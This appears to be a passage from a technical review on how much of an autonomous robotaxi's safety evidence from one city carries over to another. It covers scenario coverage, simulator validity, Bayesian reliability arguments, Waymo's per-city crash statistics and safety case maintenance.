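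*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule that keeps untested classes from disappearing from the total. After t tests without a failure, it estimates the probability of failure as 1/(2 + t). An untested class therefore gets a probability of one half, and snow would contribute 250 failures per 10,000 scenarios, which is a poor forecast. Testing 498 snow scenarios without a failure would reduce that contribution to 1 per 10,000, if those tests resemble the snow scenarios in the city.

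Reweighting also fails if the rates within familiar classes change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a general formula for separating this effect from a change in the mix. Let pᵢ be the old shares and gᵢ the failure rates in the new city. Summed over all classes, the change in the failure rate is

F(new) − F(old) = Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)fᵢ + Σqᵢ(gᵢ − fᵢ).

Suppose local tests show 2 failures per 10,000 on dry days instead of 1, and 30 on rainy nights instead of 20. The overall rate is then 5.5, 3.4 higher than in the old city. The new mix of conditions accounts for 1.9 of the increase, and the greater difficulty of those conditions accounts for 1.5. The operator could reduce the first part by suspending service on rainy nights. To reduce the second part, it would have to find out what makes the new streets harder and perhaps retrain the software.

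*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates two sources of performance loss. It first compares performance on inputs that are common in both domains, which shows whether the relation between input and correct answer has changed. It then measures the loss on inputs that were rare or absent in training. If much of the loss comes from these inputs, the old data may be of little use, and the developer may have to collect and label new data.

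Old results don't determine the new rates gᵢ, so the operator has to retest some familiar classes as well as the new ones. Driving models performed worse on unfamiliar streets in the same cities, which suggests that this retesting is more than a formality. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a move to another country, like a thorough retraining of the software, as something that may change the failure rate.

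An overall failure rate can be correct while the rate for one class is unacceptable. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. The system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. With equal numbers of each group, the average just about meets the requirement, though the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. An operator that sets a limit only for the whole city could similarly overlook an unacceptable rate for cyclists at night.

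### Finding scenarios with no counterpart

*Coverage* is how fully a set of scenarios includes the relevant conditions and events in an ODD. *SCOUT* (2025) defines it over all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards, and no finite set of tests can include them all. A practical measure therefore needs a list of categories.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, combine categories of scenario with descriptive tags. A category might be a *cut-in*, where another car moves into the lane ahead, and a tag might record a vehicle on the left. If N is the number of recorded scenarios for one pair of category and tag, then

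coverage(n) = sum of min(n, N) over all pairs ÷ (n × number of pairs).

Each pair can contribute at most n, so thousands of cut-ins in dry weather cannot make up for missing ones in rain. An operator could take the tags from the new city's conditions and count its old scenarios for each pair. The old evidence contains no scenarios for any pair with N = 0.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six sites on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and described them with 18 tags. Every pair had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. But the tags covered only cars, lorries and their positions and movements. The percentage depends on which tags are included, and a tag for cyclists would have revealed an obvious gap.

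A second measure, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, can reveal missing categories. For the motorways, this share was about 75%. In the remaining moments, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten categories, and adding a category for an empty lane ahead would have raised the share to 100%. If an operator applies this measure to recordings from the new city, the moments outside every category are worth examining. Some will show empty road, but others may show unfamiliar behaviour, such as drivers edging out at junctions.

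VV Methods (2024), a German project coordinated by Bosch and BMW, includes a similar check. Developers divide the domain into a finite set of base scenarios, argue that the set is sufficiently complete, and then must confirm during validation that no unknown scenario turns up.

A single combined score can hide a gap. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates tools that generate test scenarios on six equally weighted aspects of the ODD, including the diversity of regional traffic rules. A tool with the lowest mark for traffic rules and full marks for everything else would score 85 out of 100, though it would be a poor choice for testing a car being moved from left-hand to right-hand traffic.

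Even full coverage does not show how safe the vehicle is. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that coverage records which situations testers have tried, while risk also depends on how often each situation occurs and how often the vehicle fails in it. They conclude that testers still lack a sound rule for when to stop testing.

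### Does the test suite match the city?

*Representativeness* describes how closely the frequencies in a test suite match those at the place of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For the old and new mixes above, the mismatch is half of 20 + 5 + 7 + 8 percentage points, or 0.20.

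Shifts with the same distance can affect safety differently. If the 20 percentage points that dry days lost had all gone to dry nights, the distance would still be 0.20, but the failure rate would be 2.5 per 10,000 instead of 4.0. An operator should look at which classes gained share and use the distance only as a rough check.

Since the true mix in the new city is unknown, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from an initial estimate and update it with local observations. The initial estimate counts as n₀ imaginary observations. If it gives a class the share y, and k of n real observations fall into that class, the updated share is

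(n₀y + k) ÷ (n₀ + n).

Repeating the calculation with a low and a high n₀, the number of observations the initial estimate counts as, gives a range. Suppose weather records suggest that 10% of scenarios will take place on rainy nights, and 8 of the first 40 local scenarios do. With n₀ between 5 and 20, the updated share is 17% to 19%. This range understates the operator's uncertainty because it reflects only doubt about how much weight the initial estimate deserves. It leaves out sampling error, and with just 40 observations, the observed share of 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

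Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published an example with invented data, in which a suite of 1,600 test scenarios deliberately includes too much bad weather, darkness and heavy traffic. They report a distance below 0.005 between the suite's mix of scenarios and the road mix, but their stated adjustments should produce a distance of roughly 0.1 from the assumed road mix. The reported distance is apparently so small because the example also uses the suite's own counts as its observations of the road. They themselves warn about this kind of dependence, because test scenarios and estimates of the road mix often come from the same limited data and can therefore omit the same things. A useful check needs separate observations from the new city.

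A test suite can be useful without being representative. Testers have good reason to include extra rainy nights, since failures are more common then. They can correct for the excess by reweighting the results, but reweighting can't make up for a class of conditions that the suite leaves out.

### Choosing between simulator, track and road

Once the operator knows which scenarios it needs, it has to decide where to run them. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, describe both the test and the facility in the same format as an ODD, with four additional attributes. These are protection from hazards, the complexity of tests that the facility can handle, the fidelity of the surroundings and the fidelity of the system under test. Each has three levels. A program then checks whether a facility meets every requirement of the test.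 The usual strengths and weaknesses are:

| Test environment | Protection from hazards | Number of tests it can run | Fidelity of surroundings | Fidelity of the system under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | High | High | Usually lower | Usually lower |
| Simulation with real components | High | Medium | Usually low | High |
| Test track | Low | Low | High | High |

Their case study concerns a lorry that reverses into a loading dock while a fixed camera checks the area behind it for people. Low sun can blind the camera. Skoglund and colleagues judged that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, could not reliably reproduce the glare when the sun was at most 10° above the horizon and within a certain range of compass directions. For a test in that range, the program rejected CARLA and selected a scale-model truck with real hardware. The range depends on the camera's position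 and direction, so an operator in another yard, with the camera facing another way, would have to work it out again before reusing the allocation.

The method can catch an unsuitable choice, but a person still has to assign the levels, and an error in them will carry through to the result. The number comparison is also crude because it accepts any required value up to the facility's limit, so a facility rated up to 40°C would pass for a test at −30°C.

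For the robotaxi, a track is a sensible place to measure braking on wet cobbles, which depends on real tyres and surfaces. A simulator can vary the path and speed of a cyclist in the dark thousands of times without endangering anyone. It is harder to choose a test method for local drivers' reactions at junctions, because they must be recorded on the road before a simulator can include them.

### Is a simulator still valid in another city?

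Suppose the operator has compared its simulator with road tests in the dry city and found good agreement. That supports using the simulator for the dry city, but the simulator may still misrepresent reflections from wet stone or behaviour at narrow junctions, because the comparison hardly involved either. Like the autonomy software, the simulator has been validated only for certain conditions. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025) recommends *validity frames*, which state the environmental conditions and engineering assumptions under which a simulation model is valid.

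A simulator's rainfall setting doesn't establish that its rain will affect sensors as real rain does. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare both the simulated rain and its effect on perception with real measurements. A setting of 5 mm/h might produce the right amount of water but drops of the wrong size, and so disturb a camera or lidar differently from real rain. Whether this matters depends on the task, since a simulator could be good enough for testing the detection of lorries in rain but not pedestrians.

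According to *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), visual similarity between simulated and real images does not show that a perception model relies on the same evidence in both. For instance, a model might detect a simulated cyclist by a sharp outline that real cyclists lack. Passing the simulated test would then not show that the model can detect cyclists in the city.

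A more direct check is to run the same event in several environments and compare the results. *SSP* (2026) does this for cut-ins and for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users crossing the road, using synthetic video, CARLA and a proving ground. The environments still differ in other ways. Synthetic video can contain physically impossible motion, CARLA can alter the details of a manoeuvre, and safety limits affect what testers can do on the proving ground. The comparison also covers only one second, so it may miss later braking. If the results disagree, at least one test is therefore misleading, but finding out which one takes further work.

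An operator moving to a second city could recreate a sample of locally recorded scenarios in the simulator and compare the simulated outcomes with the recorded ones, class by class. Comparing only averages could hide differences, since the simulator and the road could have the same failure rate but different failures. Traffic needs a separate comparison because a simulator with the right roads can still lack local driving habits, as the map-based simulators of Wang and colleagues did.

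### Testing the gaps hardest

Haensel and colleagues devised a rule for dividing a limited number of tests among classes when a fleet moves to another city. For failure-free tests, the number in each class is roughly proportional to the square root of the class's frequency, so a class that is four times as common gets about twice as many. After a move, they add tests only to classes that have become more common. In a simulation with street patterns from Chandigarh, India, and Lübeck, Germany, adding as many tests as the calculation required kept the estimated risk below a set limit throughout the move.

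The rule suits the software it was tested on, which steered a simulated car along a given path and had to cope with a burst tyre, but did not have to recognise house fronts or traffic lights. A class that has become less common could still have become harder for a learned perception model, and the rule would assign it no new tests. An operator could use the rule to choose most of its tests and reserve some for a sample from every class.

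If a hazard is more common in the new domain, the vehicle must handle each occurrence more reliably to meet the same safety target. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, assume that a pedestrian appears in front of a car once per 1,000 hours on an urban road at 50 km/h. They allow one impact above 40 km/h per billion hours, so at most one encounter in a million may end in such an impact. In a city where pedestrians appear ten times as often, the limit would be one in ten million. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes storing frequency estimates with each scenario in a test database. An operator reusing such a database in a new city would have to replace those estimates, and a test that the vehicle passed for the old city might then count as a failure.

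Testing scenarios as often as they occur in real traffic is a slow way to find rare failures. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) simulated cut-ins with gaps of up to 90 m, sampled in proportion to how often human drivers leave them. The safest of three vehicle models crashed in 0.066% of cases, or about once in 1,500 cut-ins. Almost all the other cut-ins were harmless and revealed little about where the vehicle fails.

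Testers can search directly for *critical scenarios*, combinations of conditions that carry a risk of harm developers need to address. For a cut-in, the search might vary the gap and the difference in speed. The search program runs a few combinations in a simulator, scores how close each came to a collision, slightly changes the most dangerous ones and repeats the process. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, explain that harm often requires both a condition that triggers an error, such as glare, and a situation in which the error is dangerous, such as a short gap at high speed. Glare that hides a car for a single camera frame usually does no harm, because the tracking software retains the car from earlier frames. For a new city, the search should therefore vary the unfamiliar conditions together with the surrounding traffic.

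A search can find failures that have little effect on everyday safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of operation. They argue that fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing a few common ones, and that the common ones turn up in ordinary driving. The operator should therefore weight each failure by how often its conditions occur locally and by the harm it could cause, rather than treat the number of failures found as a failure rate.

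Some failures may also come from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for failures with several simulators, then repeats each failure in one or two others and counts only the failures that recur. This removes many false alarms, but all the simulators might still lack the same feature of the new city.

### Driving in the new city before service

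Developers who collect driving data in a new city for retraining can also use those drives as tests. In *shadow driving*, a person drives while the automated system processes the sensor data and plans a path without controlling the car. The recordings show how often each scenario occurs and which objects the perception software missed, and they contain events that fit no known category.

Shadow driving provides less evidence about whether the system's own driving would have been safe. If the software would have braked and the human did not, nobody can observe what would have happened next, including how other drivers would have reacted. A difference from the human's path may also be harmless, since there is often more than one safe way to drive. Good scores on planned paths can be misleading too. In the nuPlan tests, a retrained planner improved on these scores but drove worse.

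In *supervised driving*, the system controls the car and a trained person can take over, so other road users respond to what the system does. But a good supervisor prevents the failures that the operator wants to count. After each takeover, engineers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They often do this by rerunning the scene in a simulator, so the estimate depends on that simulator. A cautious supervisor will also take over more often than a relaxed one using the same software. Zhang and colleagues consider takeover reports far from sufficient for judging risk.

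Local driving is also scarce at first, so operators should choose when and where to do it. If rainy nights make up a tenth of all scenarios, a fleet driving at random would need about 310,000 scenarios to collect the 31,000 rainy-night ones calculated above. Sending cars out whenever it rains after dark would require far fewer, and the operator could reweight the results afterwards. Some differences can be tested only in certain seasons. A fleet that arrives in May cannot test its perception on real snow in that city until winter.

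## How much can a safe record in one domain count towards another?

An operator's record of safe driving in one city can replace some of the testing in a second. How much it can replace depends less on the length of the record than on how sure the operator can be that the new city is no more dangerous for its software. In the most recent worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain replace about 120 in the new one. That example concerns unchanged software moving to easier conditions. If the software changes or the new conditions are not easier, the old record may not replace any testing.

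### The cost of starting afresh

Suppose the operator ignores the old record and wants to show that the robotaxi fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios in the new city. If the failure probability is p and the scenarios are independent of one another, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A vehicle right at the limit should have little chance of passing such a test. For a confidence level C, that chance must be at most 1 − C, which gives

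n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p).

With C = 95% and p = 1 in 1,000, the vehicle needs 2,995 failure-free scenarios. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. One failure during the test raises the requirement for the 1-in-1,000 limit to about 4,700 scenarios.

Real scenarios are rarely independent. Three thousand encounters at the same twenty junctions contain less information than 3,000 spread across the city. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubt about independence in the calculation.

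*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more frequent, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the American rate.

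Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 figure of 275 million, but the match means little because they assumed a constant failure rate and no deaths, whereas Waymo's miles come from five cities and many software releases. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it still has too few miles for a statistical comparison.

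### Five cities in one average

Waymo also publishes its figures by city. The human benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would have had such crashes in the same areas.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
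| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human crash rate varies more than threefold between cities, so a pooled benchmark can be misleading. Los Angeles has Waymo's highest crash rate and the second-lowest human rate. Waymo's cars there would appear to have 77% fewer injury crashes against the pooled benchmark, instead of 65% against the local one. The pooled result also depends on where the company drove. Counting only the miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles would give a reduction of about 68%.

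The ranking of cities also depends on which crashes are included. Jang's estimates, which included every reported crash, gave Austin the highest rate of four cities, but Austin has the lowest rate in Waymo's figures for injury crashes.

Waymo builds its benchmarks from local police records and traffic counts, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adds an allowance for unreported crashes. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. None of the five cities has much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

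*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 and used the incident reports to select only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than the human rate overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

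Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71. Waymo assumes that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Adjusting for this explains almost the whole gap in Phoenix (1.33 versus 1.95), but in San Francisco it would raise 1.27 only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the entire urban area, while Waymo concentrates on the parts it serves. Waymo does better than human drivers under either benchmark, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than a single percentage suggests.

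An operator entering a new city therefore needs a benchmark for the streets it will serve there. Even a good benchmark does not show how the operator's software will perform on those streets. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

### Beliefs the assessor can defend

Bayesian statistics accounts for what the operator knew before testing, which the requirement of 3,000 scenarios does not. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But when there are no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that choosing a mathematically convenient curve can add unjustified assumptions.

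In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor (the person preparing the safety argument) states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

For example, suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where failure-free tests have the most trouble ruling it out. After n failure-free scenarios, the confidence is

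0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 scenarios instead of 3,000. The 3,000-scenario test limits how often an inadequate vehicle would pass, whereas the 1,730-scenario result is a 95% probability that this vehicle is adequate, if the assessor's 80% is right.

The 80% needs to be justified, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests doing so with simulations, experience with similar systems, and verification of the parts that do not rely on learning, such as a simple monitor that stops the vehicle. The learned parts are the hardest to provide evidence for, because no one can yet prove that their design is correct.

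### Linking two domains

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend the method to a second domain. In their example, a vehicle has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to use that record to support a claim about spring and summer. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Let A be the failure rate per scenario in the old domain and B the rate in the new one. Both are unknown.
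2. The assessor is 80% confident that A is at most 1 in 10,000, and 80% confident that B is.
3. The assessor is also 90% confident that B is no higher than A. This is the *no-worse-than assumption*. The reason for it here is that adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.
4. Any joint prior for A and B that satisfies these statements is admissible. After m failure-free scenarios in the old domain and n in the new one, each possible pair of rates gains or loses weight in proportion to (1 − A)ᵐ(1 − B)ⁿ.
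5. The result is the lowest probability, among all admissible priors, that B is at most 1 in 1,000.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain give 84.4% confidence on their own and 89.9% when combined with 1,000 scenarios from the old domain. They calculate that those 1,000 scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

These numbers do not quite match the formulas in earlier work. The one-domain formula above gives 82.7% for 200 new scenarios alone. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) derived a two-domain formula for the same kinds of belief. It gives 84.7% when 1,000 old scenarios are added. By that formula, the old scenarios replace about 160 new ones. The saving is modest by either calculation. An operator that would otherwise need 1,730 new scenarios for 95% confidence saves less than a tenth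 of them.

The approach began with stationary equipment, such as the protection system of a nuclear reactor. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied replacing old software with a version its developers believe is better. French railway law and American medical device approval already relied on similar comparisons, but Littlewood and colleagues found no formal account of what the developers' belief implies.

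They showed that confidence in an improvement can be weak evidence by itself. If the old failure rate is exactly one in a million and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could still be about 10%, because the remaining 10% of the assessor's belief might be that it fails every time. Later versions of the method therefore add a separate belief about the new system or domain, like the second statement in step 2.

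### Why the credit levels off

The prior that produces the lowest confidence in the seasonal example has only four possibilities. The table, calculated with Salako and colleagues' formula, shows how the probability of each changes as failure-free scenarios accumulate in the old domain, before any testing in the new one.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | No driving | 1,000 old scenarios | 10,000 old scenarios |
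|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 82.2% | 72.0% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 13.0% | 28.0% |
| **Confidence in the new domain** | | **80%** | **82.2%** | **72.0%** |

Each success in the old domain makes it less likely that the vehicle is inadequate in both domains. But it also makes it slightly more likely that the vehicle is perfect in the old domain and inadequate in the new one, because a perfect vehicle is a little more likely to succeed than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios. With these beliefs, the credit peaks at about 2,200 old scenarios, which replace about 260 new ones. After that, further successes in the old domain lower confidence that the vehicle is adequate in the new one.

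The first success in the old domain also lowers confidence in the new one, from 80% to 77.8%, because it rules out a vehicle that always fails in the old domain, and under this prior such a vehicle would have been adequate in the new one. Confidence takes about 380 scenarios to recover. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stop their example at 1,000 old scenarios and describe the credit as levelling off, so the eventual decline lies outside the range they show.

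The result is also very sensitive to the no-worse-than assumption. If the assessor were 87% confident in it instead of 90%, no number of old scenarios would raise the result above the original 80%. Evidence about two cities is very unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 87% from 90%.

A safe record in one domain can count for much more in another if there is strong prior confidence that the second is no more dangerous. Salako and colleagues consider a company that has tested a vehicle in one city and wants to deploy it in another. The company is 90% confident that the rate of fatal crashes is at most 1 per 10 billion miles in each city, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 1 per 100 million miles in the second, which is roughly the human rate. Without the first city's record, it would need 75.5 million fatality-free miles in the second. If it is also 95% confident that the rate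 is no higher in the second city, their formula reduces this to about 17 million, given about 460 million fatality-free miles in the first. With only 80% confidence in that claim, the first city's miles would not reduce the requirement.

A stronger form of the no-worse-than assumption removes the strange effects. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call it *unconditional improvement*. The assessor must be 90% confident that the new rate is no worse than the old one, whatever the old rate is. An excellent record in the old domain then can't lower confidence in the new one. As the record grows, confidence in the new domain approaches 90% before any local testing, and the operator needs about 830 new scenarios to reach 95%, instead of 1,730. The benefit still levels off, because evidence about the old domain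 cannot remove the 10% doubt about how the two rates compare.

The stronger assumption fits some changes well. For example, a vehicle with an added independent safety monitor should fail only in situations where it would have failed without one. The assumption fits a move to another city less well, because an excellent record in the old city may partly come from having memorised its streets. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which very good performance in one domain implies inadequate performance in the other, but a milder version of that pattern is a realistic risk for a model that has memorised its home city.

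### Fewer hazards, more failures

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their no-worse-than assumption with the fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%. That is relevant evidence, but it concerns only how often difficult conditions occur. Suppose adverse scenarios fail at 1 in 1,000 in both domains, while the failure rate in ordinary scenarios rises from 1 to 20 per 100,000. The overall rates are then:

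| | Adverse scenarios | Ordinary scenarios | Total failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 14% at 1 in 1,000 | 86% at 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 |
| New domain | 9% at 1 in 1,000 | 91% at 20 in 100,000 | 2.7 |

The new domain has fewer hazards but almost twice as many failures. Although both totals are below the seasonal example's limit of 1 in 1,000, the no-worse-than assumption is false, and the error could change the verdict if the limit were stricter.

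According to Salako and colleagues, a domain with fewer difficult situations is safer if the failure rate within each type of situation stays the same and the assessor has correctly identified which types are difficult. These assumptions are plausible for hardware with known limits, but much less so for learned software in another city, where ordinary streets can become harder too. They are easier to defend for the same vehicle on the same streets in another season, although low sun or summer crowds could still violate them.

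Testing the condition directly takes many scenarios. In the example above, the two domains would be equally safe if the failure rate in ordinary scenarios rose to 6.4 per 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that level would take about 46,500 failure-free ordinary scenarios in the new domain, whereas assuming the condition holds reduces testing by only one or two hundred scenarios. In practice, confidence in the condition has to come from other evidence, such as tests of how much unfamiliar surroundings affect the perception software.

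Developers commonly retrain their models for a new city, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates for future work. With a retrained model, the assessor has to compare the new software with the old as well as the new domain with the old. If the assessor is 90% confident in each comparison, the combined claim might deserve only 80% confidence, because the two doubts can add up. With the beliefs in the seasonal example, 80% is too low for the old record to have any value. A developer may also retrain a model to drive faster or more smoothly, which is no reason to expect fewer failures.

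The no-worse-than assumption is also the wrong starting point for a move to harder conditions. The robotaxi in the dry city will meet more rain in the second one, and its assessor can hardly claim 90% confidence that the failure rate will not increase. But the assessor may still be able to use the old record to bound the increase. If the failure rate within each class of scenario stays the same, the overall rate can rise by at most the largest factor by which any class's share grows. In the earlier example, rainy nights grew from 2% to 10% of scenarios, the largest proportional increase of any class, so the overall rate could rise at most fivefold. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 in the new city, the old record would have to show a rate below 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 failure-free scenarios. The bound depends on good estimates of the new mix of scenarios, and it fails if the new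 city adds an untested class such as snow.

### Other ways to borrow evidence

Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old failure rate as the prior for a domain or system that is certainly better can give optimistic results, even though it seems cautious. Suppose the old rate has an 80% chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance of being 1 in 100. The new rate has the same 80% chance of being 1 in 10,000, but a 20% chance of being 1 in 1,000, so the old prior is more pessimistic before testing. A thousand failure-free tests practically rule out a rate of 1 in 100, so the calculation with the old prior gives an expected rate of 1.0 per 10,000. The same tests are much weaker evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, so the correct expected rate is 1.8 per 10,000.

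*Discounted priors* count each old scenario as a fraction of a new one by raising the likelihood of the old results to a power w between 0 and 1, so that m failure-free old scenarios count as w × m new ones. A weight of 0.12 gives the same credit as the seasonal example, 120 new scenarios for 1,000 old ones. But here the credit keeps growing with the number of old scenarios. At the same weight, 25,000 old scenarios would count as 3,000 new ones, and the operator could claim 95% confidence without any local tests.

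The method assumes that one number can express how relevant the old domain is, but an assessor cannot estimate that number from failure-free data. A vehicle that fails once in 100,000 scenarios and one that fails once in 10,000 will both usually complete 1,000 without a failure, so their records look the same. The assessor could choose a low weight and cap the total credit, but would have to justify both choices separately.

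*Hierarchical models* use the differences among several earlier domains to predict the failure rate in the next one. They treat each domain's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution from the records of all the domains. Littlewood and Wright (1996) already considered using data from other execution environments, as well as other products, in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*. Littlewood and colleagues note that nuclear engineers have used two-stage models of this kind, but caution that the assessor must specify a prior for the common distribution itself, which is even harder than specifying one for a single failure rate, and that the earlier systems must be similar enough to the new one.

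Waymo's injury figures roughly illustrate what such a model can do. The five city rates average 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the cities were random draws from a normal distribution, the rate in a sixth city would have a 95% chance of falling between about 0.2 and 1.1. Even the upper end is well below the human benchmark in all five cities. Data from a single city, even over 271 million miles, could not support this prediction because they would not measure variation between cities.

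The weak point is the assumption that the cities are random draws. Waymo chose its cities and prepared its service for each of them, and none has a snowy winter. The interval might be reasonable for another warm American city that Waymo prepares for in the same way, but it would be much less convincing for Oslo or for a company with different software. Five cities also give only a rough estimate of how much rates vary between cities, and an operator with one city cannot estimate that variation from its own record.

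An operator can also collect the missing evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance that the fleet will operate without failure for a limited period. The operator starts with a small fleet and little exposure, and each failure-free period supports greater exposure in the next. A thousand successful scenarios are weak evidence about the next million but much better evidence about the next hundred. The operator still needs some initial confidence that the software is safe in the new city, and people on the streets there bear part of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

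## Which parts of the safety case have to be done again?

An operator that moves its robotaxi to a second city has to redo the parts of the safety case that depend on conditions the move changes. Bench tests of the brakes usually still count, but measurements of how well the software detects pedestrians mostly don't. The developer has to check compliance with traffic rules one rule at a time. This way of sorting evidence comes from older industries such as nuclear power, and it works well when engineers have written down the assumptions behind each claim. It works less well for learned software, which can depend on features of a city that nobody has listed. If the developer also retrains an end-to-end model, very little of the evidence about the car's behaviour carries over without new tests.

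### How a change spreads through a safety case

A safety case begins with a broad *claim*, for example that the robotaxi is acceptably safe in the dry city. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how engineers divide such a claim into narrower ones until *evidence*, such as a test report, directly supports each one. The *argument* explains why the narrower claims add up to the broader one. *Assumptions* state the conditions under which a claim should hold, such as a road surface of asphalt or concrete. Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where lines connect each claim to its evidence and assumptions.

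Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, trace a change along the links between claims, evidence and assumptions. If a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, the engineer marks the claim that rests on it, and then the claims above. If an assumption changes, the engineer marks the claim it belongs to, the claims above that one and everything beneath it. The marks show only where the change might matter, so the engineer then examines each one and decides whether the evidence still supports the claim, needs to be supplemented or no longer supports it. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for every "no impact" decision, because one mistaken decision can hide all the later consequences.

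The engineer can repair a damaged claim by adding evidence, restricting the conditions or weakening the requirement. Each repair is also a change, so the engineer has to trace its effects. For instance, a lens cleaner might help the robotaxi's camera in rain but spray water onto a nearby lidar sensor.

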